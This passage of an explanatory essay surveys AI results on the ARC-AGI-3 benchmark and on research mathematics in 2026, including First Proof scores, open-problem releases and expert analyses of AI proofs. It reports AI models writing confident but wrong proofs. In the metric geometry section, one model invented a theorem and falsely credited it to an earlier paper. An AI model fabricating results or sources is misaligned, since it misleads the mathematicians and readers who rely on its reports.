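If a fairly good human player needs *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. Thinking between actions does not lower the score.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5 percent. The foundation contrasted this with people, who "can solve 100% of the environments". But a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games, which is still far ahead of the models but by less than the foundation's comparison suggests. The foundation also designs these tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize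 2025* (2026), so a low score at launch is weak evidence of how models do on unfamiliar tasks in general.

In the game recordings analysed in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. Models also mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and wasted actions on the wrong rules. GPT-5.5, for example, played the game ls20 as if it were Breakout. The models' broad knowledge hurt them here, much as surface similarities mislead people looking for an analogy.

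Success could also mislead a model. Opus 4.7 won the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept acting on that theory and never recovered.

### A rise from 1 percent to 100

When the test came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores improved rapidly, within months. The table gives scores in percent.

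| | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3 | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5 | 7.8 | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 30.2 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
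| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |

Fable 5.2's standard score comes from the results the foundation released on 4 December and is slightly higher than the 79 percent reported in November. ARC Prize does not name the setup behind the model's 97.7 percent, but the lower standard score implies that it was an adapted one.

News coverage often compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but those scores come from different setups. On the standard setup, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent, which is still a very large rise for two months. The scores from the spring are harder to compare. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation reworded the standard prompt around June to invite models to carry information forward, and did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost.

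### The dispute over test setups

OpenAI started the dispute in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text as before.

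Chollet accepted settings like these. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguishes general-purpose settings that any customer can use from setups built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The second kind can be very misleading. A setup from researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The high score depended on a strategy people had designed with certain games in mind.

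The adapted setup in the table contains no such strategy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup passes on only the notes a model saves, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much the model depends on retaining what it has already worked out. Differences in learning can't explain the gap, because both setups run the same weights on the same games, and neither can help from a designer who knew the answers.

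Memory may matter more than long reasoning in these games. GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The adapted score is the better measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because human players also remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. The standard score also tests whether the model can choose what to write down for a reader who will remember nothing else. A person rarely needs that skill in a twenty-minute game. It matters much more in a research project that lasts for months and exceeds any model's memory, so the lower standard score shouldn't be dismissed as an artefact.

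Neither score measures intelligence by Chollet's full definition, because both count actions in the game but not prior knowledge or training. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. But its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 to $21 per game tried.

Training on similar games may also explain part of the rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning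 thought this was consistent with training on that type of game, though the results can't show what was in the training data. Opus 5 also scored only 30 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so the results may not apply to the models that now score close to 100.

### From new puzzles to new techniques

Even with generous allowance for practice, these results show that models can solve some problems whose answers aren't already written down. The private games have no published solutions, and a model that returned memorised moves would make no progress in them. The best models can also find a good way to represent unfamiliar material, which GPT-4 couldn't do with shuffled alphabets. GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them.

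The results provide much less evidence about whether models can invent techniques or concepts. Every game can be solved by some members of the public using only core knowledge, usually within minutes. On the four levels of novelty, a solution ranks as a new problem or at most a new combination. Astra's shorthand was new to the game, but writing rules in symbols is an old technique. A score of 100 percent is consistent with the "no new techniques" view.

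Low scores were just as poor a guide to research ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when, according to OpenAI, it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about whether certain networks always have a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. The test setup explains part of this contrast, but even the 38.3 percent that OpenAI got on the easier public games was below its estimate for an average person, although very few people could have solved the conjecture.

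The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. This will be hard to do with puzzles. A task that untrained people can solve in twenty minutes probably doesn't need the kind of invention that took mathematicians years, but a task they can't solve would remove the comparison with untrained people. Research-level tests such as First Proof, which uses questions from mathematicians' unpublished work, lack that comparison.

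## Whether models fail where no solution has been written up

Research problems with no published solution directly test the claim that models can only return what others have written. The test requires counting failures as well as successes, but companies mostly announce successes. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao described the record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

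Some projects report their failures as well as their successes. In 2025 Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short of it for the other eight.

### Ten unpublished lemmas

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians started First Proof, which tests AI systems on problems that people have solved but whose solutions are unpublished. According to *First Proof* (2026), most of the first ten problems were lemmas from larger works whose main results were beyond the AI systems of the time. The organisers posted their own proofs encrypted and gave entrants about a week. The rules barred human mathematical help.

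The organisers also ran public models on the problems. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of those two. An archived copy of an organiser's website contained a sketch of the proof for another problem, but the models failed to fill in the gaps. The public models therefore solved one of the eight problems without a known write-up. That is close to what sceptics would predict, though eight problems are very few.

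Companies did better with their own systems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI thought six of its ten solutions were probably correct, and experts later accepted about five. A majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that writes, checks and revises proofs.

These scores are only rough success rates. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems the company used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts. Its staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, which was against the rules, according to siliconreckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, later estimated that AI had solved six to eight of the ten problems (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*), but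 nobody had formally graded the round.

Wrong proofs far outnumbered correct ones. In Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Williams said a model will produce a confident solution about 90 percent of the time. Many entrants didn't know enough about the subject to check what their models had written. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was impressed that some answers were right but said the models were also "generating a huge amount of garbage".

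### The graded rounds

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves, under rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Contributors supplied ten problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, after checking that several public models couldn't solve them in 30 minutes. Each system then had 24 hours to answer all ten without human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymous solutions much as journal referees would, and a solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

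A third round followed in October. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. The table gives the results of both rounds. The October scores come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Most entries were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times and checks its work.

| Round | System | Main model | Solved, of 10 | Cost |
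|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | – |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
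| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

A technical fault prevented ProofCouncil from answering one of the June problems. Luck also affects scores when there are so few problems. A system that solves half of all such problems would score seven or more on about 17 percent of ten-problem tests.

The June results allow a rough comparison of problems with and without a write-up. One problem was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that its author had already proved in print. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting the published proof, two without citing it. On the other nine problems, 14 of the 35 submissions (40 percent) passed. A published solution to a close variant probably helped, but submissions also passed without one. However, some of those nine problems also resembled published work, and referees of one thought the systems might have taken its key technique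 from earlier papers.

Contributors also estimated how long six of the June problems took people to solve, or would take them.

| Problem | Human time | Submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | About two weeks, a third of the time | 0 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
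| Stochastic equations | Four or five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | Four or five months | 2 of 3 |

The systems did best on the two problems that people had solved fastest, but two systems also wrote essentially flawless proofs for the problem that had taken two mathematicians months. This suggests that the models are not simply shallow, since shallow models should have failed on the problems that took people longest. Human time is only a rough measure of depth, however, because it includes false starts.

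Breadth didn't always help where it should have. The contributors thought the main difficulty of one probability problem was noticing a connection to a known conjecture in another area, which takes wide knowledge. None of the systems made that connection, but ProofCouncil still passed with a different and partly novel argument.

Many of the failed solutions worked through routine steps in detail but skipped the hard one. On the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. ProofCouncil spent $951 on the same problem without solving it, but its answer made clear that the proof was incomplete.

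In October the organisers introduced negative marks so that a wrong answer would score lower than no answer. Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right, or 60 percent. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got 70 percent right, so declining to answer half the problems didn't make Siege's answers more reliable than Astra's. The open-weight system, Humanize, made major errors in every submission. But each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, according to First Proof (2026).

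### Problems that nobody has solved

Each First Proof problem has a fairly short solution that somebody has found. An open problem may not have a short solution, and a conjecture may be false.

The research organisation Epoch AI runs a set of mathematical tests called FrontierMath. Its Tiers 1–4 contain solved but unpublished problems written and reviewed by experts, while a separate collection, Open Problems, contains questions that nobody has answered, according to *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026). A model that answers one of these questions has produced a new result. Epoch tests leading models on the collection around the time they are released. It doesn't require solutions in Lean, partly because nobody can predict how hard they would be to formalise, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. OpenAI also moved to open problems when its models reached the top of its existing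 mathematics benchmarks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

The Erdős problems provide the longest record, but the first solutions AI found for them had already been published. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about problem 339, which seemed too easy to still be open, and it found an existing solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Scientific American reports that by February AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding old papers. For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already settled problem 1089.

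Some apparently new proofs also had precedents. In January GPT-5.2 Pro proved problem 397, but Liu notes that the problem had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Tao's count of about fifty by March is therefore a better estimate of the number of new solutions than the total of 100. Tao estimated the success rate at only 1 or 2 percent, and it was lower still in one study of 700 Erdős problems, where Aletheia solved four open ones by itself, or 0.6 percent.

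The lack of literature on almost all of the fifty problems is evidence against the view that models only repeat published solutions. But it also suggests that few people had tried these problems, so they may have been easy for anyone who took the time. The solutions show that models can go beyond existing texts, but not that they can succeed where experts have failed.

In May an internal OpenAI model solved a much better-known problem by disproving a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Erdős had offered $500 for an answer. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, so neglect can't explain the result. But OpenAI chose to announce it, and a success rate can't be calculated from one announced success.

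### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved or made major progress on ten open problems, including several famous ones. The company said the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it wrote Lean proofs of all ten results.

That price excludes failed attempts. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. If it had tried 100 problems at $200 each, the ten solutions would have cost $20,000. That would still be cheap, but the success rate would have been 10 percent.

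Brown added that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem and could have had the model think for much longer. The failures therefore showed what the model couldn't do on a small budget. After the announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable each proved one of the ten results in an ordinary chat. Both had apparently been capable of this before anyone asked, although the people who asked already knew that a proof existed and could choose the right question.

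A model may also be able to borrow ideas that have not been published. According to Liu, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas in the August results came from their own unpublished work.

### Four thousand problems in October

In September OpenAI said that a model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not name them. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts and said it had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts covered 372 families of results, equal to about 9 percent of the number of problems tried. Most came from a single prompt and used an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result.

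However, a family isn't always a solved problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 63 percent full solutions and another 27 percent solutions of special cases, so the success rate depends on how the special cases are counted.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published family of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
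| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row is a minimum, since a proof without a Lean version may still be correct. The first row may also leave out successes. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 manuscripts and withdrawn three others, which shared a sign error and had no Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 hardly change the success rate, but readers had had only a few days to find mistakes.

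Cost is harder to estimate. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours of computing costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI paid for about 11 attempts per published family, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000. A few results cost more because they didn't come from the standard procedure. One was the proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region that would have none if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

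The October problems were not all neglected. The solutions covered 90 of the 500 problems on an AI-compiled list of the most important open problems in mathematics. That is 18 percent, compared with 9 percent overall, although the omission of minor results would make important problems look easier by comparison. The list also doesn't show how many of the 500 OpenAI tried. Still, if models succeeded only where few people had looked, one wouldn't expect them to solve such a large share of the important problems.

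OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and nobody outside the company can repeat the run on the unreleased model. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat claims about solving problems in one attempt as unverified until they can replicate the results. A Lean proof can show whether a theorem is correct, but not how many attempts the model made before finding the proof.

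Even less is known publicly about the success rate behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced it, published a Lean proof of about 17 million lines with a short note, and outsiders can't tell from these how many approaches failed first. The proof does show how quickly a list of failures can go out of date, because in August Brown had said that OpenAI had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

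### A random sample of conjectures

When problems are chosen at random, the results don't depend on which problems companies pick or which results they announce. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took 200 conjectures from 200 recent mathematics papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all of them, Sol Pro tried those Sol left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that were still unresolved. Each later model could read the earlier attempts.

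The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. Each one was checked by a fresh copy of the model that had produced it, and 84 percent were accepted, which would be about 105 of the original 200 conjectures. The median cost per conjecture in each round was between $0.41 and $1.71.

Jenne and colleagues warn against reading this as the rate at which models solved open problems. The checker might make the same mistakes as the solver. A counterexample might also exploit an omission in the conjecture, as when a model used the trivial group, which has a single element, to refute a statement about groups. In the first two rounds, the reviewing model classified about 60 percent of the accepted counterexamples as being on a specialist's standard list of things to try.

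Nine of the accepted proofs concerned conjectures that a later paper had settled. Models could search the web in the first round, so these were not clean tests of originality, though three of the nine proofs used an independent argument.

A success rate on "open" problems can be high partly because of which problems are in the sample. Authors publish some conjectures after years of failing to prove them, and others without having tried very hard. Many of the latter are unsolved only because nobody has checked the obvious cases.

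### Why the success rates don't line up

| 2026 | Problems and system | Tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Erdős problems, Aletheia | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| February | First Proof, public models | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| June | First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| August | Major problems, OpenAI's internal Astra | Unknown | 10 | – |
| October | Open problems, OpenAI's unreleased model | About 4,000 | 372 families | 9% |
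| October | First Proof, GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| October | Random conjectures, three GPT models | 200 | About 105, by AI review | 53% |
| November | Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge with Claude | Unknown | 1 | – |

The October rates range from 9 to 70 percent mainly because the tasks were different. First Proof problems have short known solutions, OpenAI's problems were mostly prominent and unsolved, and the random sample included conjectures that few people had examined. The grading standards also differed. Human referees graded First Proof, an AI model reviewed the random sample, and Lean checked some of OpenAI's results.

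The First Proof rounds are the most comparable. Public models solved two problems in February, five in June and seven in October, while the maximum length of the human proofs rose from five pages to eight and then 12. For the June round, the organisers also excluded problems that slightly weaker models could solve. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise, although it could explain the increase from June to October.

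The increase from 0.6 percent of Erdős problems to 9 percent of OpenAI's is harder to interpret. Many of the October problems were more important than the typical Erdős problem, which makes the improvement more impressive. But Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had reported a 45 percent success rate in an earlier announcement. The fall to 9 percent shows how much the rate depends on which problems are in the denominator, and doesn't mean that OpenAI's models had become worse.

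### What stayed unsolved

On three of the June problems, no system passed. For two of them, referees thought at least one solution had a workable strategy but needed substantial repairs. On the metric geometry problem, ProofCouncil made some progress but missed the most novel idea in the human proof.

OpenAI's October release covered fewer than one family for every ten problems the model had tried, so several thousand attempts led to no published result. Some well-known questions have also remained open after partial successes. In July Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, but the two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, was still open in November.

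Failed attempts often look promising. In the random sample, 75 conjectures remained unresolved after all three rounds. The median unresolved answer in the last round contained eight statements with proofs, but answers with more of these were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next round. This supports Tao's point that models have trouble identifying which intermediate results will be useful.

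However, the models could sometimes build on such results. Seven of the 11 proofs from the last round used work from earlier rounds. In the other four, the model changed its approach. The last round also used a stronger model, so the experiment can't show how many of the seven it would have solved without the earlier work.

### What experts and harnesses add

An expert can make a long argument manageable by checking the intermediate steps. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT on a problem from 1983 about whether a popular optimisation method always converges. The model kept producing incorrect proofs, but some of the steps before the error were correct and looked useful. Ryu put those steps into the next prompt and discarded the rest. This produced a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and Ryu had the full result a few days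 later.

Experts can also choose a better starting point. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and several colleagues first gave Google's models a simpler case of a problem in algebraic geometry. The models' proof revealed a structure that the mathematicians hadn't noticed. They recognised that it would extend to the general case and sketched an argument, and the models filled in the details.

A harness is meant to automate some of this guidance. Other models check for errors, send feedback and make the main model continue when it would otherwise stop. In Howlett (2026), *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Mohammed Abouzaid, a First Proof organiser, describes the effect as making the AI persist.

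Liu gives several examples from harnesses that Liu helped develop. GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof for a problem about algebraic groups, while Rethlas, a system using GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture even with expert guidance, while Pharos, another system, used the same model to find one by itself in 20 hours. These examples show that a harness can make a decisive difference, but not how often it does, because Liu selected them.

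First Proof allows a fairer comparison because models with and without a harness attempted the same problems. In June, the UCLA harness solved the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, at 41 times the cost, and ProofCouncil solved one more. In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 52 times the cost, while MerLean, which also used Astra, solved three fewer.

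## What was new in the best-known AI proofs

Mathematicians have at least partly analyzed the methods used in several of the best-known AI proofs of 2026. They have mostly found established tools that nobody had combined in that way before.

### Points at the same distance

Erdős's unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 Erdős did better by making the grid finer. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, each point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance one, because 3² + 4² = 5² allows eight slanting steps besides the four straight ones. With the best choice of spacing, the number of pairs grows like

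*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*),

where *c* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

The internal OpenAI model that disproved this in May used a different arrangement of points. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that the model built a lattice in a higher-dimensional space and cast its "shadow" onto the plane. In a simpler example of such a shadow, the numbers *a* + *b*√2, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, all lie on a line, yet each corresponds to a point (*a*, *b*) on a flat grid. Lattices like these are common in algebraic number theory, and the symmetries of the model's lattice put more pairs of points at the same distance than Erdős's grid did.

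OpenAI's staff chose the problem, asked the model whether Erdős was right, and edited what it wrote. The outside mathematicians who checked the proof and wrote a companion paper saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. One of them, Will Sawin, has already improved on the model's arrangement.

Experts describe the proof's originality differently. In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the number theorist Arul Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Both can be right, because the tools were old but had apparently not been used on this geometric question before. The proof is therefore a new combination of distant ideas.

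Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought the experts who analysed the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. They had mostly tried to prove the conjecture because they believed it. Her view is plausible, but they would have had to follow a long and difficult construction with no early sign that it would work. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto thought the model had an advantage there because it could keep going where mathematicians would feel overwhelmed, which would mean that persistence contributed as much to the proof as breadth did.

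In May, Daniel Litt thought the model had been lucky to find a famous problem where experts had missed a fairly direct approach. He added that such cases might not be rare, and OpenAI's October release suggests they aren't.

In a smaller result from the same spring, a model also departed from the usual approach. Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. They had followed Erdős in starting from probability theory. The model used a different method and produced a proof of less than a page, according to Physics World.

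### A group that shuffles cannot imitate

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube or the addition of whole numbers. It is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. For nearly every card, the shuffles must combine as the operations do, and the shuffles for different operations must send the card to different places.

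The integers under addition are an easy example of a sofic group. If *N* cards lie in a circle, a shift by *k* places can stand for adding *k*. A shift by 3 followed by a shift by 4 is a shift by 7, just as 3 + 4 = 7, and if *N* is large enough, different numbers give different shifts. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. In August, OpenAI's Astra model proved that at least one isn't.

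The result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, until he read it as he would a human paper. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, he and colleagues trace the key step to ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

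This is also a new combination, but the ideas it combines were much closer to each other than those in the unit distance proof, since both papers were recent progress towards the same question. Even so, specialists had had both papers for seven years without combining them in this way. The step looks small in hindsight, as do many human discoveries.

The dispute that followed was mainly about credit. OpenAI's first press release said nobody had made progress on the main result in any of its ten problems for at least a decade, but the two papers contradict this. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the manuscript, and blamed the company's publicity. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University made a more serious accusation about another of the ten results, an improved estimate of how densely balls can fill a high-dimensional space. The proof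 depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, but OpenAI's manuscript presented the argument as original. Miller called this research misconduct. OpenAI corrected the press release, promised small updates to the paper and said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

Missing credit also distorts judgements of novelty, since a reader who didn't know Miller's paper could have mistaken its argument for a new technique. Wood had also found very similar ideas, again uncredited, in the literature behind the unit distance proof. A reader can't tell from a finished proof whether the model absorbed an argument in training without its source or worked it out again.

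### A strip without zeros

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …,

which also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*^(−*s*)), for each prime *p*. The sum works only when the real part of the complex number *s* is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function further. The extended function has infinitely many zeros with real parts between 0 and 1. A zero with real part β adds a wave of height roughly *x*^β to the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these zeros have real part exactly 1/2, which keeps the waves as low as possible.

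The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states only that there are no zeros beyond some fixed boundary below 1. OpenAI's October manuscript puts the boundary at 7/8. As kwnorton points out in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, symmetry then confines the zeros to a strip between 1/8 and 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes up to 10^24. Ignoring smaller factors, a boundary at 7/8 limits the error in estimating that count to about 10^21, while the full hypothesis limits it to about 10^12.

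The proof works with the Möbius function μ(*n*), which is 0 if the square of a prime divides *n*, and otherwise 1 or −1 depending on whether *n* has an even or odd number of prime factors. Its first ten values add up to −1, because the 1s and −1s mostly cancel. If the values always cancel well in long sums, the zeta function has no zeros far to the right.

Bounding this sum directly is extremely hard. According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), the model placed it in a large family of similar sums, in which each term has an extra factor that depends on a parameter *u*. When *u* is the sixth power of a prime, the factor is almost always 1, so the family contains many near-copies of the original sum. If the squared sizes of all the sums add up to *B*, and *K* of the sums are near-copies, then the squared size of the original is at most about *B*/*K*. A good bound for the whole family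 is therefore enough to bound the original sum.

The general bounds for such a sixth-power family were too weak. The model rewrote the sums in terms of cubic Gauss sums, which are the coefficients of a highly symmetric function studied by Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson. That symmetry let the model replace the sixth-power factors with quadratic ones, and mathematicians already had a strong bound for a quadratic family.

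Several parts of the proof came from recent human work. *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, from Georgia Tech, credits techniques by the university's Alexander Dunn, who had used cubic Gauss sums with Maksym Radziwiłł to study a conjecture by Patterson. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that the proof uses many things people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Xie, who had an AI model read the proof and search the literature, found no earlier use of the Kubota–Patterson symmetry to bound Möbius sums. The proof therefore combines existing ideas in a new way that comes close to being a new technique.

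A combination can still be a result of the highest rank. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human would have won "an instant Fields Medal" for this result.

The proof was also usable. People edited a companion manuscript, which has a weaker boundary at 11/12, for readability. Human experts had unpacked the argument by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) appeared six days after OpenAI's release, and other work soon extended the result to larger number systems.

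### Quantum computers and influential bits

Experts have also read through and understood an early November proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with a system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The conjecture concerns how much faster a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits when the string has no special structure.

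If a quantum computer reads the string *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits with degree at most 2*T*. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit must have an appreciable influence on it. The average of a million bits shows why this is plausible. It has degree 1 and depends on every bit equally, so no single bit has much influence. For random bits, the average is nearly always within 0.002 of one half, so it hardly varies.

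An ordinary computer can use this by reading the most influential bit, substituting its value into the polynomial and repeating. After a moderate number of readings, the remaining polynomial barely varies for most strings, so the computer can guess the answer. A quantum computer therefore can't solve the problem with exponentially fewer readings for most unstructured inputs.

This was at least a new problem on the four-level scale. A specialist would have to compare the proof's method with people's earlier partial results to place it any higher. A specialist who can follow the argument can make that comparison, but for the Riemann hypothesis this work has barely begun.

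### From polynomials to primes

Alpöge and Claude took a different approach to the full Riemann hypothesis. Their argument is based on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler setting, where mathematicians had already proved an analogue of the hypothesis.

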